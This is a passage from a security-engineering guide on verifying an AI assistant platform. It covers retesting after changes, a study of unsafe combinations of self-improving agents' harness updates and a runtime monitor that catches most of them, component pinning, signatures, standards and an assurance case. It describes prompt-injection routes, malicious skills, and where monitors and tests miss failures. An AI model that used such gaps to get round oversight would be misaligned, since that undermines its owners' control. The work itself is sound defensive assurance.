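It helps to list, next to each result, the parts of the platform it depends on. The proof about *permit* depends on that function's code, so it still holds after the model is replaced. An attack success rate depends on everything in the context window, so even rewording an instruction can change it.

| Change | Evidence that usually survives | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|---|
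| New model version | Proofs and tests of code outside the model | Attack tests and ordinary tasks |
| Edited prompt | Proofs and tests of code outside the model | Attack tests and ordinary tasks, plus the search for outsiders' text if the edit inserts a new variable |
| Added tool | Code tests of the existing tools | Threat model, fuzzing of the new tool, chains that include it, the search for routes around the monitor, and attack tests |
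| Updated skill | Code tests of the platform | Review of the skill's instructions, scripts and links, a trial in a disposable sandbox, and attack tests with the skill loaded |
| Wider permission | Proofs that don't assume the old limit | The assumptions behind every claim, the count of tool combinations, attempts to reach forbidden data from the sandbox, and attack tests |

Adding a ninth tool to the example platform creates 168 new ordered triples, all of which include that tool, so a chain fuzzer can skip the old triples. Attack testers still have to test the old tools, because the new tool's description enters the context window and may change how the model uses them, as in the WhatsApp demonstration.

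Permissions can also widen when nobody has changed the platform. If a colleague shares a folder with the owner, the assistant's account may be able to read it that same day. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies, describes a purchasing agent whose permissions an organisation checks only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust it, and an attacker who compromises one minor tool inherits the purchasing agent's power to approve payments. The verifier should therefore compare what the account can access with the recorded list regularly and after known changes.

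A hosted model is harder to keep unchanged, because the platform's owner can't inspect the provider's copy. The owner can request a dated version, if the provider offers one, and run a small fixed set of attacks every day. A sudden change in the results is a reason to repeat the full test.

### Updates that are safe only separately

Testing each update by itself can miss a danger that appears only when two are in place. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, measured this on agents that improve themselves by rewriting their harness, the software around the model, including their memory, prompts, skills and tools. In their example, one update adds Bob to a group allowed to use any bank account the agent knows about, and another adds an account to the agent's memory. Either update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the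 account.

For each pair of updates and each user request, the researchers ran the agent four times: with neither update, with the first, with the second, and with both. A case qualified only if the first three runs were safe and the agent did its job with each single update. It counted as a failure if the run with both updates was unsafe. The updates came from published methods for improving agents, and nobody attacked the system. All the agents used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025.

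| Benchmark | Qualifying cases | Unsafe with both updates | Still unsafe with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 1 |
| Total | 1,411 | 43 (3.0%) | 3 |

Testing every pair of updates would have missed 18 further cases in which three updates were unsafe together, although each update and each pair had passed. Fifteen were among the 138 qualifying triples on AgentDojo, and three were among the 578 on Agent Security Bench.

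These rates don't predict how often an ordinary platform will fail, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues don't present them that way. The AgentDojo cases all came from 60 versions of one request, to calculate a refund, and every pair included the same new tool. On Agent Security Bench, the danger was that the agent would use a powerful new tool, such as one that shuts down a system, for a task that didn't need it. Suppose the agent misused such a tool in 1.5 percent of runs, whatever else had changed. The tool would usually pass when tested alone and then fail in about 1.5 percent of the combined runs, which is the rate observed. The researchers examined the tool calls and their effects for evidence that the failure needed both updates, but they don't report repeating each run. The 14 percent rate on AgentDojo is harder to explain by chance.

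Their runtime monitor keeps a map of which notes, prompts, skills and tools might jointly influence a decision. After an update, it adds possible connections near the changed part, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. When all the components in a connected group have contributed to the same decision, the monitor checks the resulting action before it takes effect.

The monitor stopped 40 of the 43 failures. Checking every action stopped 42 but added 81 to 140 seconds to each task, while the monitor added 20 to 33 seconds. An earlier method that retests the whole agent after each update missed 12. Such a test covers only the combinations that its tasks happen to trigger, so a verifier who repeats it after every update still needs rules that work at runtime.

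The score overstates how well the monitor would work for an owner, because the monitor judged each action by the benchmark's own definition of safety, which an owner wouldn't have. The experiment therefore supports the monitor's choice of which actions to check, but the owner would still have to write the rule for judging them.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. With *n* items in each of three components, the number of groups that take at most one item from each component and include at least two is

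3*n*² + *n*³.

Ten items in each of the three categories give 1,300 possible groups of two or more items, with at most one from each category. Adding one note to memory creates another 11² − 1 = 120 groups. On the example platform, "save memory" can add a note every day, so the configuration can change even when the owner installs nothing. No security claim should depend on what the notes contain. Testers can enforce this by filling the memory with hostile notes before an attack test.

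### Keeping track of outside components

Suppose the owner wants to add a weather MCP server and a skill for expense reports. The verifier starts an inventory that records each component's source, exact version, permissions, credentials and outside addresses, and who reviewed it and when. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend such a registry and a list of approved tools and versions.

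A version number alone doesn't reliably identify a component, because its author can publish different files under the same number. The inventory should also contain a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. With a modern hash function, nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same hash. The platform recomputes the hash whenever it loads the component and refuses to load it if the hash doesn't match. Snyk, a security company, describes the same control for the tool descriptions that an MCP server supplies, so that the server can't swap in a malicious tool after approval. This check would have blocked the changed description in the WhatsApp demonstration.

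A hash covers only the content used to compute it, not a helper program that the expense skill tells the agent to download. The verifier should keep a reviewed copy of every such file and pin it too. A weather server on somebody else's machine is harder to verify because its operator can change the code without changing the tool descriptions. The owner can run a reviewed copy locally, or assume that the server may become malicious and limit what its responses can affect.

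Reviewers have to read a skill's instructions as carefully as its scripts, since the malicious finance skill on ClawHub caused harm through its instructions. For the expense skill, they would ask why each step needs the tool it uses. After an update, they should check the changed lines and reread the whole file, because a new sentence such as "apply this to all attachments" may be harmless in itself but change what an old instruction does.

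Each component should have its own credential with only the access it needs. If the weather server and the mail tool shared a key, a thief who took it from the server could read the owner's mail, and the owner couldn't revoke the key without stopping both components. A tester can check the separation by requesting the mailbox with the weather server's key. The request should fail.

To remove a component, the owner has to delete its files, revoke its credentials, take its entries off the permission lists, and delete the scheduled tasks and notes it created. To test the removal, the verifier plants a unique phrase through the component beforehand. After the removal, the verifier starts a new session and checks that the phrase is absent from the model's input and that the old credentials no longer work. Restoring an earlier version of the code doesn't restore the earlier memory, so a platform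 that supports rollback needs dated copies of both.

A pinned component doesn't receive security fixes, so the owner has to follow advisories for everything in the inventory. An owner who had pinned nanobot at its first fix, for example, would have kept the flaw that a website could exploit. If a serious advisory appears, it's usually safest to disable the component, test the new version and then update the recorded hash.

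### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets anyone with a public key check that the holder of the matching secret key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI models, so that an organisation can confirm that a model is authentic and untampered.

A signed file can still be unsafe. The author of a signed skill may be malicious or careless, or someone may have stolen the author's key and signed with it. Authors can also sign statements about a file, such as a claim that it passed a security test. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), leaves users to decide whose statements they trust before they check a signature. If a statement turns out to be false, users can stop trusting its author, but by then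 they have already relied on it.

If the platform accepts any skill with the author's valid signature, it will accept next month's version without review. A pinned hash restricts it to the version the verifier examined. The signature is still useful when the verifier first obtains the file, to check that it came from the author. After that, the platform can check the hash every time it loads the file.

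### What standards and official guidance require

The document closest to a verifier's checklist is OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. Its current stable version, 1.0, has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including one on agents and one on MCP. Each requirement has a level from 1 to 3, and OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems. According to OWASP's *Preface*, an assessor can confirm every requirement by testing, inspection or audit.

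*C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, a pre-release draft of the chapter on agents, contains good examples of testable requirements. One requires the platform to verify a tool's package before loading it. A tester can change one character in the package and see whether the platform refuses it. Another allows each approval to work only once, so a tester can present the same approval twice. The draft put the package check at level 2 but a similar check on prompts from a remote source at level 3, so an owner who aimed for level 2 could have left remote prompts unverified.

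The requirement numbers changed before release. In the draft, requirement 9.4.3 concerned logs that reveal tampering, but in version 1.0 it concerns the regular replacement of agents' credentials. A contract that cites the standard should therefore state the version, as OWASP advises.

Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* summarises the standard's released chapters for LRQA, a company that sells security assessments. The MCP chapter requires a platform to have a list of permitted servers and to screen tool responses for injected instructions. A tester can confirm that a screen exists and measure how much it catches, but a determined attacker can beat a screen that meets the requirement. The standard can't determine who belongs on an owner's list of approved recipients, so the owner still needs separate security claims.

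NIST, the US standards institute, has published less that a verifier can use so far. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. (A September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The overlays for single agents and for groups of agents were still proposals when NIST updated the project's page on 20 October, so nobody can yet test a platform against them. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December. It provides common terms but no tests to pass. The second post in NIST's blog series on agents' identity and authorisation is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

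Only some of the advice in the six-agency guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, can be tested. A tester can check whether the platform refuses an agent whose key isn't in the registry. The recommendation to define legal accountability in a policy requires only a document, and the advice that agents should consider how far to trust their data sources is too vague to test. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended minimal permissions, human approval for sensitive actions and regular adversarial testing.

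The agencies also warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". This is fair for tests that depend on how a model responds to particular wording, but too pessimistic for checks on ordinary code, such as a proof that the recipient check accepts only listed addresses.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. One is to verify containment before restarting an agent after an incident, which a tester can do. The document's definition of a "control incident" excludes actions directed by the operator or an attacker, so the owner of the example platform needs a broader definition that covers theft through prompt injection. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber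 controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the US government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for model tests and notes that it is voluntary.

The Cloud Security Alliance asks for detailed assessment records in its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)*, with a new assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. Confirming that these records exist doesn't show whether the platform resists an attack, but the records help a verifier work out which configuration an old result describes.

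| Document | Status | What a verifier has to show |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's verification standard | Version 1.0, undated, with 1.01 in development | That the platform meets each requirement at the chosen level |
| NIST's overlays for agents | Proposed, as of 20 October 2026 | Nothing yet |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Draft of 9 November 2026 | Nothing, because it only defines terms |
| Six-agency guidance (Australian Signals Directorate) | Published 1 May 2026 | Some testable controls and some policies |
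| Key practices (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Version 1.0, October 2026, voluntary | Readiness to detect, stop and report incidents |
| Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines | Version 1.1, undated | Records of regular assessments |

Two more documents may become useful for testing. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) released a new Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks risks using data from real incidents. It also received the donated Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend the project's guidance to enforcing rules while agents run.

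No single security framework seems to cover everything. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. The best, from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, reached 65.3 percent coverage. The paper also reports that no framework covers a majority of any single category of threat, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The exact scores deserve little weight because a language model generated the original threat list and a single certified professional did the first review.

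### An assurance case for one claim

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim to its evidence and states the doubts that remain. Engineers use a similar document, called a safety case, for railways and nuclear plants. An assurance case is more useful for a release decision than a collection of test reports because it shows which steps in the argument have no supporting evidence.

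The earlier claim was that the example platform never sends mail to an address outside the owner's approved list. The verifier divides this claim into four smaller ones, keeping the same attacker and assumptions. The results here are invented for illustration.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The check accepts only addresses on the list | The proof about *permit* | The mail server may interpret an address differently |
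| 2. Every email passes through the check | With the monitor set to refuse everything, no tool could send mail. The container has no network access | The tester may have missed a route |
| 3. Only the owner can change the list or the check | Attempts to change them with all eight tools failed | A flaw in the container software could expose them |
| 4. The owner runs the configuration that the verifier tested | The platform compares every component's hash with the inventory when it starts | The provider may change the model |

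Suppose the platform sends mail to an address *a*. By claim 2, *permit(a, L)* was true for the stored list *L*. By claim 1, *a* is in *L*. By claim 3, *L* is the list the owner approved. By claim 4, all of this applies to the platform now running. Doubt about the model does not weaken this argument, because the first three claims hold for any tool calls a model might make.

The doubt about the mail server is more serious. Suppose the tester gives 10,000 generated addresses to both the check and an isolated copy of the server, and their results differ for 12, all with unusual punctuation. The server might then deliver a message somewhere that the check never approved. The developer could make the check refuse everything except plain addresses, prove the new version and repeat the comparison. If the second run shows no differences, the simpler format is better evidence that the check and the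 server will treat addresses the same way than the number of addresses tested, because an attacker wouldn't choose addresses at random.

Another problem is that one entry on the approved list is a family mailing list. A cousin can add members to it, so mail sent there may reach a stranger and still satisfy the claim. The owner replaces the entry with each relative's own address. Nobody can rule out that a relative forwards mail automatically, so the owner has to accept that risk or remove that relative's address.

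The verifier also includes 300 independent attack attempts, none of which got a message to an unapproved address. This is far from proof that a message can never reach one, but a successful attack would have helped to locate a mistake in the argument.

Doubts add up across the case. If each of the four smaller claims has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as

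4 × 5 percent = 20 percent.

These percentages are judgements, so they're most useful for finding the weakest part of the argument. The weakest part here is probably claim 2, because it depends on the tester having thought of every route.

### Release, restrict or refuse

The owner should release the platform only if current evidence supports every part of the case and the remaining doubts are acceptable. If removing a feature or narrowing a permission would close a gap, the owner can make that change and test it. The owner should refuse to release the platform if a known counterexample remains or the evidence comes from a different configuration.

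The decision on the mail claim is to restrict the platform. The assistant may send mail only to plain addresses that belong to individual people, the container stays off the network, and the platform loads no component outside the inventory. Allowing "run command" to download software would remove part of the evidence for claim 2, so the owner should refuse that change until a test confirms that the container still can't reach a mail service.

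That decision doesn't settle whether to release the whole platform, because strong support for one claim can't make up for the failure of another. "Fetch page" can still leak private data, so the separate claim about strangers and the owner's files fails. The owner has to restrict that tool as well, or refuse to release the platform with access to private data.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give stricter advice, recommending that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A business that followed this advice wouldn't let an assistant read clients' mail, however good its recipient check. The agencies also recommend introducing agents in phases and giving them more access and independence only as evaluations support it. On the example platform, "send mail" could at first save drafts for the owner to send, and the owner could check how often the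 assistant addresses a message to the wrong person.

The written decision should state the approved configuration, the restrictions, the accepted uncertainties and the changes that would end the approval. It should also name someone who can disable "send mail" if a security advisory for the gateway appears outside working hours.
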